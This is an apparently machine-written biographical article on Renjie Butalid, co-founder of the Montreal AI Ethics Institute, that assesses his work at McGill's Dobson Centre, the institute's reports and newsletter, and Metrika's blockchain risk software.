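# Renjie Butalid, co-founder and director of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

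## Education, start-ups and McGill's entrepreneurship centre

Renjie Butalid is a Canadian technology executive and the director of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that he and Abhishek Gupta founded in 2018 to teach the public about the ethics of artificial intelligence. AI ethics is the study of what people should and should not do with AI. It covers questions such as whether a bank may let software refuse a loan without giving a reason, and who is responsible when a faulty face-recognition match leads to an arrest. MAIEI describes its purpose as "democratizing AI ethics literacy", where literacy means the ability to understand how AI affects society and to question how people use and govern it. The institute publishes a newsletter, research summaries, a dictionary of terms and a collected report on the field. Butalid edited the latest edition of the report, *The State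 of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026), with his colleague Connor Wright. He is also vice president of business development at Metrika, whose software helps financial institutions manage the risks of digital assets (things of value that exist as entries on a blockchain, such as cryptocurrencies).

Butalid has a BA in economics from the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, and an MA in international relations from Corvinus University of Budapest. The source for both degrees is a World Economic Forum biography, *Renjie Butalid*, which reads as if he or his organisations supplied it. There is no particular reason to doubt the degrees, but the biography gives no graduation years, so it is hard to place his studies against his first jobs. According to the same biography, he won a scholarship in September 2025 to the Wadham Experience, a programme for senior leaders at Wadham College, Oxford.

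### Waterloo, Igniter and NextDayBetter

The earliest firm date in his career is 23 February 2012, when the Waterloo Region Record, a local daily newspaper, included him in its 24-page feature *40 under 40* (2012). The newspaper was looking for "unheralded leaders", according to the University of Waterloo's *Scott Leatherdale honoured in Waterloo Region's top 40 Under 40* (2012), a notice about a professor on the same list. A year later, the university described the list in *Two Environment alumns named in regional top 40 under 40* (2013) as 40 local residents under 40 who were making an impact on the community. Butalid's biographies call this local honour "Top 40 Under 40", which a Canadian reader could easily mistake for Canada's Top 40 Under 40, a separate national award.

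It is less clear what he had done in Waterloo to earn it. The local library's index entry for the feature lists 17 names, including his, and subjects such as the Balsillie School of International Affairs, the Kitchener-Waterloo Multicultural Centre and a group called Ignite! Waterloo. The subjects cover all the honourees together, so linking him to the Balsillie School because of his degree in international relations would be a guess.

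His first two known jobs are listed in the episode notes to PNR's 2017 podcast interview, *The next generation of entrepreneurs with Renjie Butalid*. He was Director of Ventures at Igniter, a "digital and social innovation agency", at some point before he became Head of Global Expansion at NextDayBetter, a New York start-up. PNR described NextDayBetter as a storytelling platform for diaspora communities (people living outside the country they or their families came from). It grew from 2 cities in 2013 to 9 cities across 4 countries in 2015, and PNR credited Butalid with leading that growth.

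That is a real expansion for a young company, though the number of cities doesn't show how many people took part or whether the business made money. NextDayBetter later presented itself differently. *Ryan Letada*, a speaker biography of its chief executive and co-founder on the site of AIGA, an American design association, describes it as a media company that tells immigrant stories, with an agency arm that makes campaigns for clients such as Mailchimp and Doctors Without Borders.

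In 2013 he also joined the Global Shapers Community, a World Economic Forum network of young people who run volunteer projects through groups in their own cities. The Forum's current page lists him among the alumni, though the biography on the same page still describes him as a member. He also belongs to the Banff Forum, a Canadian network of people from business, government and non-profits who meet to discuss public policy. These memberships are better evidence of his connections than of what he had achieved by then, since neither is a prize for a piece of work.

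### How the Dobson Centre's programmes worked

He then became associate director of the McGill Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship at McGill University in Montreal. The investor John Dobson set up the centre in 1988, and it belongs to the university's management faculty. Butalid must have joined between 2015, the last year PNR gave for his work at NextDayBetter, and the summer of 2017, when he already had the title. In Branswell's *Ready, set, pitch! McGill entrepreneurs make their case* (2017), an article in the university's alumni magazine, he described in some detail a tour the centre had run in 2016, so he may well have been there by then.

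He oversaw three programmes that formed a sequence, which he outlines in McGill University's *McGill Dobson Centre Associate Director interviewed on PNR podcast* (2017). New teams began in the McGill Lean Startup Program, which was for people who had an idea but did not necessarily know how to turn it into a business. There they prepared for the McGill Dobson Cup, the centre's start-up competition. Teams that won the Cup could then develop their companies further over the summer in the McGill X-1 Accelerator.

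The Cup ran for three months and was open to students, professors and recent graduates from any faculty. According to the McGill Reporter's *Dobson Cup receives $4-million contribution from National Bank*, teams got academic instruction along with feedback from entrepreneurs and executives who served as mentors and judges, and the best teams shared more than $100,000 in seed funding each year.

X-1, which the centre launched in 2015, was a programme for teams that were further along. It ran for ten weeks from June to August and prepared start-ups to meet investors and launch in the autumn. According to McGill University's *John Dobson Foundation makes its largest donation to McGill* (2017), at least one member of each team needed a tie to McGill, and the teaching followed Disciplined Entrepreneurship, an MIT method for taking a new product towards launch. Outside experts ran weekly workshops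 on general skills such as public speaking. The 2017 intake had more mature companies than before, so the centre added mentors from the teams' own industries, who met founders to discuss that week's problems.

There were eight teams that year, and not all of them were students. Saccade Analytics, a team of two professors and three postdoctoral researchers, was developing software that analyses eye and head movements to help clinicians diagnose dizziness and concussion. A McGill MBA graduate and her husband, a former head chef, ran Kiffin, which served restaurant-quality food in company offices.

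The summer led up to Demo Days, where the teams gave five-minute pitches to alumni and potential investors in Montreal, Boston, San Francisco, Toronto and New York. Butalid told Branswell that founders should use the time to show that the problem was big, the market was large, their solution had the best chance of working and the team could deliver it, rather than try to tell the company's whole story. He said a pitch had succeeded if it left "five, six, seven, 10 people coming up to you afterward".

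The tours were also meant to introduce founders to investors and to McGill graduates who had built companies. The centre took founders to these meetings between pitches, and Butalid thought they explained part of the tours' success. Founders asked one graduate, Daniel Saks of the software company AppDirect, how he had found his first customer.

Angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) had approached several of the teams during the summer, and he and the centre advised the founders to wait. A serious investor would still be interested after Demo Days, when the founders might have several to choose from. This is sound bargaining as long as the investor does come back. It also fits his general aim of training founders to ask the right questions, since they still had much to learn about hiring a team and raising money.

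### The results, and his share in them

PNR reported that by September 2017 the centre had 125 active start-ups and had trained 2,600 McGill entrepreneurs, and that its start-ups had raised $100 million. The centre itself had just raised $2 million. McGill had published nearly the same numbers in July, but said the centre had mentored "more than 2,200" entrepreneurs. The gap is probably due to the difference between training and mentoring, or to loose rounding.

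Most of this cannot be Butalid's doing. The totals were cumulative, and McGill announced them in the context of the centre's whole history since 1988, while he had been there for about two years at most. The change during his time is a fairer measure. In November 2018 the McGill Reporter wrote that more than 150 start-ups were operating and had raised $200 million, twice the amount of 14 months earlier. That is fast growth, but McGill did not break the total down by company, and one or two large investments can increase such a sum substantially, whatever the centre's staff do.

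According to his World Economic Forum biography, Butalid "led the expansion" of the centre, "raising over $8 million and securing a Top 10 global ranking".

Two large gifts to the centre date from his time there. In July 2017, the John Dobson Foundation gave X-1 $2 million, the money PNR had mentioned, which was to last ten years, according to *McGill University's X-1 Accelerator receives $2 million from John Dobson Foundation*, a report on the Canadian start-up news site BetaKit. On 19 November 2018, McGill University (2018) announced $4 million from National Bank for the Dobson Cup, bringing the total to $6 million. McGill also promised the centre additional support of its own at that time, without naming a sum. That support, or a number of smaller sponsorships, could account for the other $2 million. The Dobson Foundation later gave another $3 million, but this probably does not belong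 in the sum, because the McGill Reporter's *Dobson Centre receives $3M gift to bolster entrepreneurship at McGill* places the gift under Marie-Josée Lamothe, who took over the centre in 2019.

The $8 million is more believable as the amount the centre raised while Butalid was there than as the amount he brought in himself. He was the associate director, and when McGill announced the gifts it quoted the directors of the day, Gregory Vit in 2017 and Robert Mackalski in 2018, and did not mention him. Both donors also had ties to the centre that were older than his. The foundation was John Dobson's own, and National Bank had sponsored the Cup since 2011. Butalid may still have played a large part, since an associate director who runs the programmes may do much of the work of persuading a donor to pay for them.

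The ranking is easier to confirm. UBI Global, a Swedish data and advisory firm that compares business incubators, released it in Toronto on 22 February 2018. Nardelli's *McGill Dobson Centre ranked among world's top incubation programs* (2018), McGill's own announcement, lists the centre eighth among university-managed incubators and quotes Butalid calling the result "a meaningful form of validation from our international peers". Toronto Metropolitan University (2018), which had its own incubator in that category, also listed McGill eighth, with the University of Toronto fourth.

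The top-10 claim is true, but the ranking was eighth place in one category. UBI Global chose 259 finalists from 1,370 submissions and was fairly generous with its honours. Meyer's *World Rankings of University-linked Business Incubators and Accelerators 2017* (2018), the firm's own summary, lists more than 90 programmes that received a rank or some other recognition. A 2025 version of the World Economic Forum's *Renjie Butalid* named UBI Global as the source of the ranking. The current version omits the name, so a reader would not know where to start checking the claim.

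The centre did not demonstrably repeat the result while he was there. McGill University's *Dobson Centre sits among world's best university business incubators* (2019) reports a place in UBI Global's top 20 for 2019–20, but the firm had put that list in alphabetical order for the first time. The better-known successes came later, in Lamothe's time. CNW's *McGill's Dobson Centre ranks as World Top 5 University Business Incubator* (2023) records that UBI Global placed the centre in its world top 5 for 2021–22. The McGill Reporter's *From Innovation to impact* puts the total raised by the centre's start-ups at some $400 million in 2019 and $3.7 billion four years later.

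Butalid's time at McGill seems to have overlapped only briefly with Lamothe's. According to McGill University's *Recap of McGill Startup Tour 2019*, he was still associate director on 10 September 2019, when he gave opening remarks to more than 600 people at the Montreal Demo Day. Lamothe appeared there as the new executive director. A later McGill staff list, in a document that cites rankings from 2020, has Lamothe at the top and does not include Butalid. He therefore left after the Demo Day, probably within a year or so.

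An undated McGill University notice titled *Ethics* describes Butalid as both associate director of the Dobson Centre and a co-founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It also reports his view that Montreal had a chance to lead in developing ethical frameworks for AI.

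## Co-founding the institute and moving into digital-asset risk

Butalid was still at the Dobson Centre when he and Abhishek Gupta founded MAIEI in 2018. Gupta was in his mid-twenties and worked on machine learning as a software engineer at Microsoft in Montreal. He also gave McGill as his base on his website, so the two may well have met through the university. Either before MAIEI or at about the same time, Gupta started an AI ethics meetup group that met every two weeks to study one aspect of the subject in depth.

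In his foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025), Butalid explained why he had co-founded the institute in 2018. At the time, he wrote, policymakers and technologists dominated the discussion of AI governance, the rules and institutions that control how people build and use AI. He remembered the discussion as technical, driven by industry and largely closed to the public, including the people whose lives AI would shape.

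Both founders had ties to the technology industry, though. One was an engineer at Microsoft and the other helped start-ups find investors. That doesn't make their complaint wrong, and they were probably in a good position to see who was being left out. But the institute was asking the public to question an industry it had been close to from the beginning.

### What Butalid said in 2019

The Montreal Gazette interviewed Butalid for a feature on 30 March 2019, which is a better record of the early institute than the foreword. At that point MAIEI was running meetups and panels, planning a fellowship, working on a curriculum with Dawson College (a public college in Montreal) and forming partnerships with companies. Butalid told the newspaper that the institute aimed to "help define humanity's place in a world that's driven by algorithms".

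This was the institute's position as much as his own, and Gupta's biography in its *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) has almost the same words. Butalid returned to the idea in 2025, when he ended his foreword by asking what role people want humanity to play in a future that algorithms increasingly shape.

He also asked who decides what counts as good. The question is awkward for anyone who promotes "AI for good", since a bank, its customers and a regulator may disagree about whether the same lending software is good. The meetups at least let more people answer it. The company partnerships are harder to reconcile with his question, because a company that pays for or hosts a discussion of ethics has some influence over what people discuss.

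Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist then at McGill, was sceptical in the same article about voluntary responsible-AI initiatives. A company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and nobody can stop it. MAIEI had no power to enforce anything either. It could teach people enough to ask for rules that somebody else would enforce, but that approach is slow and uncertain.

### Who did what

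An undated staff list from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives Gupta's title as "Founder, Principal Researcher, and Director" and Butalid's as "Co-Founder and Director". Gupta wrote on his website that he founded the institute. The institute's current *About* page names both men as founders in its first sentence, then honours Gupta under the heading "Honoring Our Founder".

This is little evidence of a dispute. McGill University's notice *Montreal puts stake in ground for ethical AI* already called Butalid a co-founder on 1 April 2019, so nobody added the title after Gupta's death in 2024. The titles do suggest that Gupta was the intellectual lead, and the institute's publications from those years support this.

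The main ones were the first six volumes of the institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (SAIER), published between June 2020 and February 2022, at first about once a quarter. They were mostly digests. A chapter on privacy, for example, would open with remarks from an expert or a member of staff, followed by long summaries of research papers and short summaries of news articles. They also included some original essays. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the historian Edward Higgs compared face-recognition systems with older attempts to read character from people's faces. One of his examples was a 2016 paper whose authors thought they had taught a computer to recognise criminals. Its critics argued that they had built a smile detector, because only the convicts looked glum in their photographs.

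Butalid's documented part in this work is small. The credits of Volumes 2, 3, 4 and 6 include him in the "full team behind the report", and from Volume 3 onwards they list him as co-founder and director. Volume 4's table of contents names the writer of nearly every piece, and he is not among them. Gupta wrote seven of its 31 research summaries, all of its news summaries and the founder's note. He was also the primary contact for every volume from Volume 2 on, including Volume 5, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) released in July 2021.

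A director can do a great deal for a publication without writing any of it. Judging by his job at McGill, Butalid probably looked after partners, money and outreach, and he was the one who talked to the Gazette about company partnerships. His exact role is still a guess, because his entry on the staff list mentions his fundraising at the Dobson Centre but not what he did at MAIEI.

BCG Gamma, the data-science arm of Boston Consulting Group, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, helped pay for at least one of the institute's volumes, *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. Borealis AI's interim head, Kathryn Hume, wrote the opening remarks for its chapter on discrimination. Gupta later became director for responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group. But the volume's first chapter was a long essay attacking Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher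 whom the company had pushed out the month before. So the institute was willing to criticise a large AI company, though similar criticism of a sponsor would be more impressive.

Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, praised the institute's reports in her foreword to Volume 2 for cutting through hype, looking at what organisations were actually doing and being free to read. She also thought that, like most work on AI ethics, they were mostly about the West and for the West. Gupta made a similar complaint about the field in his introduction to the same volume. By the institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the team had added its first contribution in Spanish, which is a start, but one text in roughly 300 pages doesn't change much. In 2025, Butalid acknowledged that many regions were still missing.

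Butalid later adopted an idea from this period, "civic competence", the institute's term for knowing how public decisions about AI are made and how to influence them. Gupta had used the term in the title of a TEDx talk, *Civic Competence Against the Invisible Hand of AI*, which he described in Volume 4 as a call for people inside and outside the industry to question the technology around them. Butalid credited Gupta with a belief in civic competence when he dedicated Volume 7 to his memory.

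### The move to Metrika

By early 2025 Butalid was also vice president of business development at Metrika. Metrika (2025) listed him as its contact in a press release of 25 March, the earliest dated record of him in the role.

It is less certain when he joined Metrika, but the evidence suggests some time between about 2021 and March 2025. In his 2025 foreword he wrote that he had "since then" been "building a venture-backed startup in digital assets and risk management", without naming the company. He had just mentioned both 2018 and 2024, so "then" could refer to either year. If the startup is Metrika, it can't literally mean 2018, because Metrika did not exist until 2019 and he was at McGill until at least September of that year. The institute's staff list is weak evidence for a later date. It must date from the spring of 2021 or later, because it puts people who worked on Volume 4 among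 the alumni. It gives outside jobs for Gupta and for the faculty director, Marianna Ganapini, but only a previous one for Butalid, so he may not have been at Metrika yet.

Metrika fits his description. *The Block's Blockchain monitoring startup Metrika raises $14 million from Coinbase Ventures and others (2021)* reports a funding round led by the investment firm Neotribe Ventures. But "building" here should mean helping a company grow, as it often does in start-ups. Metrika's founder and chief executive is Nikos Andrikogiannopoulos, according to his ServiceNow speaker biography, and Butalid's own biographies do not list Butalid as a founder of the company.

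According to the World Economic Forum's biography, he is responsible for revenue growth and for partnerships with financial institutions, credit rating agencies and regulators. His title is also given there as adviser on "GTM & Partnerships" (GTM, or go-to-market, is the plan for selling a product). He leads Metrika's business development worldwide, according to his speaker biography for the Point Zero Forum, a conference on finance and technology. He or his employers probably supplied this text too. He also advises Untether Labs, a start-up that uses AI to manage healthcare operations and staff, according to the World Economic Forum page.

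Butalid's job at Metrika follows fairly naturally from his work with start-ups at McGill, though it is further from AI ethics. He wrote that AI's effect on financial services is "immediate, not theoretical" in his start-up work, but Metrika describes its product almost entirely in terms of blockchains.

### What the company sells

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep together, so that no single bank or registry controls it. Metrika began by monitoring those computers. In 2022, MIT News described its tools as a way for the communities that run blockchain networks to spot faults and track performance. The company then turned towards finance. In *New funds will grow its product offering with financial institutions*, which announced further investment, Metrika said it had tripled its revenue in 2022 and wanted to expand its work with financial institutions and regulators.

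Metrika's current product is built around key risk indicators, which are measurements a firm tracks because a change in them may be an early sign of trouble. Banks already use them for ordinary operations, for example by counting failed payments per day. Metrika collects blockchain data and turns it into similar indicators, which a bank's risk staff can read without being experts in how each network works.

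A bank might lend cash against tokenized fund shares, which exist as entries on the public blockchain Ethereum. When the borrower transfers the shares to the bank as security, the transfer appears quickly, but the bank can't fully rely on it until it is final, meaning the network will no longer reverse it. Metrika's *Operational Risk Considerations for Digital Asset Innovation in Traditional Financial Markets* (2025), a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, puts the usual wait at about 15 minutes. Ethereum adds a block, or batch of transactions, every 12 seconds, and finality takes 65 to 90 blocks, or 13 to 18 minutes.

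The bank could therefore use the age of the newest final block as an indicator, with an amber warning at 25 minutes and a red one at 60, for example. Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks for about 25 minutes on 11 May 2023 and for about an hour the next day. Added to the normal 15 minutes, these stalls would have made the newest final block about 40 and 75 minutes old, triggering an amber warning the first time and a red one the second. At amber, the bank might hold back the cash until the transfer is final, and at red it might stop accepting the shares.

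The indicator wouldn't show why the network had stalled, and the limits of 25 and 60 minutes are a matter of judgement. If they are too low, staff will get used to ignoring warnings, and if they are too high, the warning will come after the cash has gone.

Other risks besides delay are that a few people may hold most of the votes on changes to a network, or that the wrong person can create new tokens. The Metrika Asset Risk Score combines measures of an asset's price stability, how easily holders can sell it, the blockchain underneath it and the soundness of its smart contracts (programs on the blockchain that carry out transactions automatically).

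In the letter, the company suggested that firms could use live scores to adjust their "haircuts", the deductions they make when they count assets towards the capital they must hold. The haircut on ordinary listed shares is 15%, so $100 of shares counts as $85. A live score would let a firm raise the haircut on a crypto asset as soon as its network became unstable. This is sensible for one firm, but if many firms relied on the same score, they would all raise their haircuts at once, which could worsen market losses.

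Andrikogiannopoulos alone signed the letter, dated 11 April 2025, and it does not mention Butalid. It is good evidence of what Metrika sells and what it wanted from the commission, but not of Butalid's views. Metrika asked the commission to make real-time monitoring of key risk indicators "a key component of any regulatory framework", a rule that would have helped its sales.

### Customers and the record up to 2026

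In the March 2025 press release, Metrika said its customers included asset managers, digital-asset issuers, credit rating agencies, regulators and G-SIBs, the banks so large that the failure of one could endanger the global financial system. Metrika rarely names these customers. The letter to the commission includes a case study of a "leading asset manager" that used Metrika to judge which blockchains were safe enough for tokenized assets. The company drew its indicators from network data, the markets where holders could resell the tokens, and financial and governance information, and it had the system working in eight weeks.

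The March 2025 release was about a trial with Moody's Ratings, the best-known name. Metrika and Moody's tested whether key risk indicators could capture operational problems in assets issued on several blockchains, such as an unhealthy network or a breakdown in governance. Metrika called the trial a success but gave no figures for how well the indicators worked, and a trial falls short of daily use by a rating agency.

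Metrika has also published papers with Chartis Research, a firm that analyses the market for risk technology. Chartis Research and Metrika (2025) announced the first paper on 9 October 2025. It proposes a new category called integrated composability risk. "Composability" means that people can build digital assets on one another. For example, shares in a tokenized fund may back a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value), which may in turn be security for a loan. A fault in the fund could then spread to the stablecoin and the loan, and a bank that checks each one separately might miss it. The problem is real enough, but Metrika sells software for measuring risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding that this risk needs measuring. Chartis Research's *Metrika*, a list of their joint work, also includes a practical guide to internal controls for tokenized money market funds.

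The second paper applied the idea to tokenized mutual funds. Chartis Research and Metrika (2026) released it on 23 March 2026. Four days earlier, they and the magazine Risk.net had held a private meeting on tokenization at the Harvard Club of New York for risk and compliance executives from banks, asset managers and rating agencies. Butalid was Metrika's contact for both papers, and the March release is the latest dated record of him as the company's vice president of business development.

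## Leading the institute since 2024

Butalid took charge of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) after Abhishek Gupta died on 30 September 2024, at the age of 31. In his foreword to Volume 7 of the institute's report, Butalid called 2024 the year he "returned to lead" it, although he had never formally left. MAIEI's reports had credited him as a director since January 2021, and he spoke for the institute in public three months before Gupta's death. His share of the work grew because he now had to cover Gupta's part as well as his own.

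Butalid described his role at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in its *Open Letter* (2024), which he addressed to supporters on 9 December. He wrote that Gupta had been "the heart and public face" of the institute, while he himself had handled operations, fundraising and partnerships. This is his own account, written while he was mourning a close friend, but it fits the early reports, which other people wrote.

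He also recalled meeting Gupta in early 2017, when Gupta came to him at the Dobson Centre for advice on funding an AI ethics community in Montreal. Butalid told him to build a start-up organisation around the community and said the resources would follow. In May 2018 Butalid registered the institute's web address. The organisation lasted, but at the end of 2024 he was still hoping to turn it into "a fully functioning institute with paid staff".

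### What he promised in the open letter

Butalid admitted closing MAIEI had at first seemed the simplest choice. After talking to friends, colleagues, advisers and the small team, he decided that the work and the community around it were too important to give up.

He also had a job at Metrika and at some point advised Untether Labs, a healthcare start-up backed by the Californian accelerator Y Combinator. It is unclear whether he still does. His World Economic Forum biography mentions the role in the present tense but is undated. His contributor entry in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*, from late 2025, names Metrika but not Untether Labs, though the entry is only three sentences long and he may not have had room for it.

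He has kept the letter's most concrete promise, which was to publish The AI Ethics Brief, the institute's newsletter, every two weeks from 10 December. Issue 160 appeared on 18 March 2025 and issue 202 on 27 October 2026, which is 42 issues in 84 weeks. That is a good record for a small organisation whose director has another job.

Butalid's other promises were larger and vaguer: 100,000 subscribers, a memorial scholarship or seminar series for Gupta at McGill, and an institute with paid staff, researchers and funded projects. In 2025 the institute's About page still listed scholarships in Gupta's memory among the uses for donations, which suggests that it still planned to offer them but doesn't show that anyone had received one.

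### Money and readers

He asked supporters to pay for a newsletter subscription, donate or discuss corporate sponsorship. He also asked past contributors to get back in touch and offer research or ideas.

The institute's policy is never to put its work behind a paywall, so a paid subscription is effectively a donation, and people who pay nothing can read the same newsletter. On its About page, the institute says its business model focuses on sponsored content and donations, and argues that this frees it from chasing clicks or selling readers' data. It can instead publish summaries of research papers, which it calls "unsexy". This is a fair argument against advertising, but it doesn't settle whether sponsors influence the institute's work. The institute doesn't name any sponsors or give any amounts in the letter or on the About page, so it is hard to tell which source of money matters most.

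By the institute's own count, its newsletter had more than 13,000 subscribers in June 2024 (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2024), more than 15,000 on 9 December 2024 and more than 20,000 in November 2025. The World Economic Forum biography gives an undated figure of over 14,000, which probably comes from the second half of 2024, since it falls between the June and December counts.

Butalid's target of 100,000 readers is possible but distant. The newsletter grew by a third in 11 months, from 15,000 readers to 20,000. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 100,000 about five years after November 2025, but if it adds only 5,000 readers every 11 months, it will need about 15 years.

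These figures all measure reach. The institute aims to enable people to do things like question a decision about AI at work or write to a politician, and a subscriber count is very weak evidence of whether it succeeds. A subscriber may delete every issue unread, and even a regular reader may never do any of these things.

### AI Policy Corner

The institute's first new project under Butalid was AI Policy Corner, a column that began in the newsletter on 18 March 2025. The institute runs it with the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University in Indiana. GRAIL's co-director, Daniel Schiff, knew Gupta from when both worked on responsible AI in industry, Schiff at JPMorgan Chase and Gupta at Boston Consulting Group. Schiff wrote in Volume 7 that he saw the column partly as a way to sustain Gupta's legacy.

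Students write most of the column. They work from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and other policy documents that GRAIL maintains with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The students first classify a document using a fixed set of categories, and two people check each entry. Then one student usually writes a short article about a policy, and a second person reviews it. By November 2025 the column had published more than 15 articles, on subjects such as deepfakes and mental health and on places including Colorado and Kenya.

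Through this arrangement, Purdue's students get readers and practice in writing for the public, and MAIEI gets regular articles from people who have already studied the documents closely. The column therefore depends on Purdue for both its writers and the database. That has not been a problem so far, and MAIEI published an edition on 26 October 2026 about a US Senate bill on how the Pentagon buys cloud computing. By then the institute had two more columns, Recess and Tech Futures.

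### How the institute made Volumes 7 and 8

Volume 7 of the *State of AI Ethics Report* came out on 4 November 2025. Volume 6 had come out in February 2022. The new volume is a collection of essays rather than another digest, and many of the contributors write about their own work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 48 essays in 17 chapters by 58 contributors, including officials from Singapore and Nova Scotia, a voice actor, and staff of the Canadian actors' union ACTRA.

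Butalid edited it with Connor Wright, the institute's director of partnerships, and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia. Its five parts cover governance, social justice, uses of AI in particular sectors, emerging technologies and collective action. Each part has introductory pieces followed by longer ones with case studies.

The institute later described Volume 7 as the product of a new partnership with Kairoi, an AI governance consultancy whose founder and chief executive is Kherroubi Garcia. The institute also listed him as its own co-editor, so the partnership may have consisted largely of his time. He did not edit Volume 8, though Butalid and Wright thank him in it.

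On 25 May 2026, Butalid and Wright put out an open call, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)* (2026). They included a draft outline, which contributors were free to change, and asked for pieces tied to something that had happened that year rather than articles that could have been written in 2023.

A writer accepted on 10 July, the last date for acceptances, had just over seven weeks to submit a first draft by 31 August. The editors were to send comments by 17 September and receive the final text by 2 October. They published the report on 10 November, the date they had announced in May. A fast schedule suits a report about the current year, but the call describes editing and copyediting with no outside review. The essays are therefore best read as informed commentary, and any surprising figure is worth checking before repeating it.

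The volume has 91 contributors, according to AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), a notice on a website about AI research. That number includes both editors and the copy editor, Kei Baritugo. Only about 15 of the 91 had written essays for Volume 7, so the open call seems to have brought in many new people. Among them were Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and two members of a film workers' union in British Columbia.

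The call especially welcomed writers from the Global South. The 91 contributors include three at the University of Pretoria and two at institutions in Brazil, while at least a third have Canadian affiliations. The group is wider than in the institute's early years but still centred on Canada.

The outline and the finished volume both have 18 chapters in six parts, but the volume's first chapter is an introduction, which leaves 17 on particular subjects. Several chapters kept nearly the same titles, including those on surveillance, military AI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and biometric data.

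The economic part changed most. Butalid and Wright had planned three chapters, on energy prices and war, on labour, and on environmental costs. They ended up with two, on workers bargaining over AI and on data centres and the communities around them. The opening chapter was going to be about "the governance vacuum", meaning the failure of international agreements on AI to appear, but it is now about participation, including citizens' assemblies. A chapter called "Oversight built for another era" replaced a planned one on democracy and disinformation, although AIhub still lists disinformation among the volume's subjects.

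The new chapter titles are generally more specific and less gloomy. The healthcare chapter, for example, went from "Equity Under Pressure" to "triage, companions and robots". This is probably because people sent in essays about particular things they had seen or done, and the editors fitted the chapters to the essays. That is a better way to make such a report than forcing the essays into a plan, though a subject could be dropped because nobody offered to write about it.

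### Memberships

According to Butalid's World Economic Forum biography, MAIEI belongs to Partnership on AI, the AI Alliance and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. MAIEI joined at least two of them while Gupta was alive, but Butalid may have arranged those memberships, since partnerships were his job.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups together to work on the responsible use of AI. MAIEI joined in May 2022, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, which joined at the same time. Gupta gave MAIEI's statement when the partnership announced its six new members, which brought the total to more than 100. The partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, later contributed to Volume 8.

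On 17 June 2024, MAIEI hosted an event in Toronto with IBM, Meta and ServiceNow, where Butalid gave opening remarks and talked about the newsletter. Three days later, MAIEI announced its membership in the AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers, founded in 2023, that promotes open AI development. Open development fits MAIEI's practice of giving its own work away, but membership also associates the institute with companies that have a commercial interest in open AI. The alliance later set up an association to advocate for open-source AI, with representatives of IBM and Meta as its founding co-chairs. Both companies release AI models openly and would benefit from policies that favour open models.

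The consortium is the most official-sounding of the three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created it to develop guidelines for measuring and testing AI, and more than 280 organisations took part. Members sign a research agreement with NIST, which in its original call expected them to contribute expertise, for example in responsible AI or in how people and AI systems work together. Members are therefore expected to do some work, but membership is not a prize or an endorsement.

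MAIEI is not among the first members that NIST (2024) listed on 7 February 2024, so it must have joined later. No public date shows whether it joined before or after Gupta's death.

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the consortium's parent, the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jimmy Huang, an adviser to MAIEI, wrote in Volume 7 that the center's new objectives included US dominance of international AI standards. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promotes the use of American AI, which is an odd aim for a Canadian non-profit to support. Some of the safety work continues, including a group on chemical and biological security.

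Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. MAIEI is not on the membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, though Partnership on AI and GRAIL are. MAIEI may have declined to sign, missed the paperwork or left earlier. Its website still listed the consortium as a partner, under the old name, after the call for Volume 8 went out in May 2026.

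## His arguments on literacy, participation and AI sovereignty

Butalid set out his own views most fully in two short pieces in Volume 7, the foreword and an essay on AI sovereignty. The foreword is about who takes part in a country's decisions on AI, and the essay is about how much a country can decide when most of its AI comes from abroad. The questions are connected because citizens who win a say over AI gain little if their government can't impose terms on the companies that supply it.

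### Literacy and participation

In his foreword for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Butalid argues that AI governance is about who has power, who controls it and how people respond when others exclude them from decisions about their lives. He thinks the people who build AI and the people who live with its effects live in separate worlds, and that governments often consult the public in ways that keep the two groups apart.

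His example is the 30-day consultation. A technology company can hand the questions to its policy staff and lobbyists, while a small charity has to find volunteers with the time and knowledge to answer them. Both may respond, so the process looks fair. In a press release from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025), he called for a move from "consultation theatre to genuine co-creation", with communities taking part.

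Canada had just held a consultation of this kind. In another chapter of Volume 7, Renée Sieber of McGill criticised its 30-day limit and its questions, which she thought heavily favoured industry. The government published its summary of the responses on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so it took much longer to review them than the 30 days it had given the public to respond. That supports Butalid's complaint, though a longer deadline alone wouldn't pay for a charity's time.

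He then argues that people need enough AI literacy to read a governance framework, know when a policy process is happening and make themselves heard. This is what he means by civic competence, the idea he took from Gupta. Knowing how a transformer works (the design behind most chatbots) is only a small part of this literacy. For example, a tenant whose landlord uses software to screen applicants may get less from a lesson on neural networks than from hearing that the city is reviewing its rental rules and will take comments until Friday.

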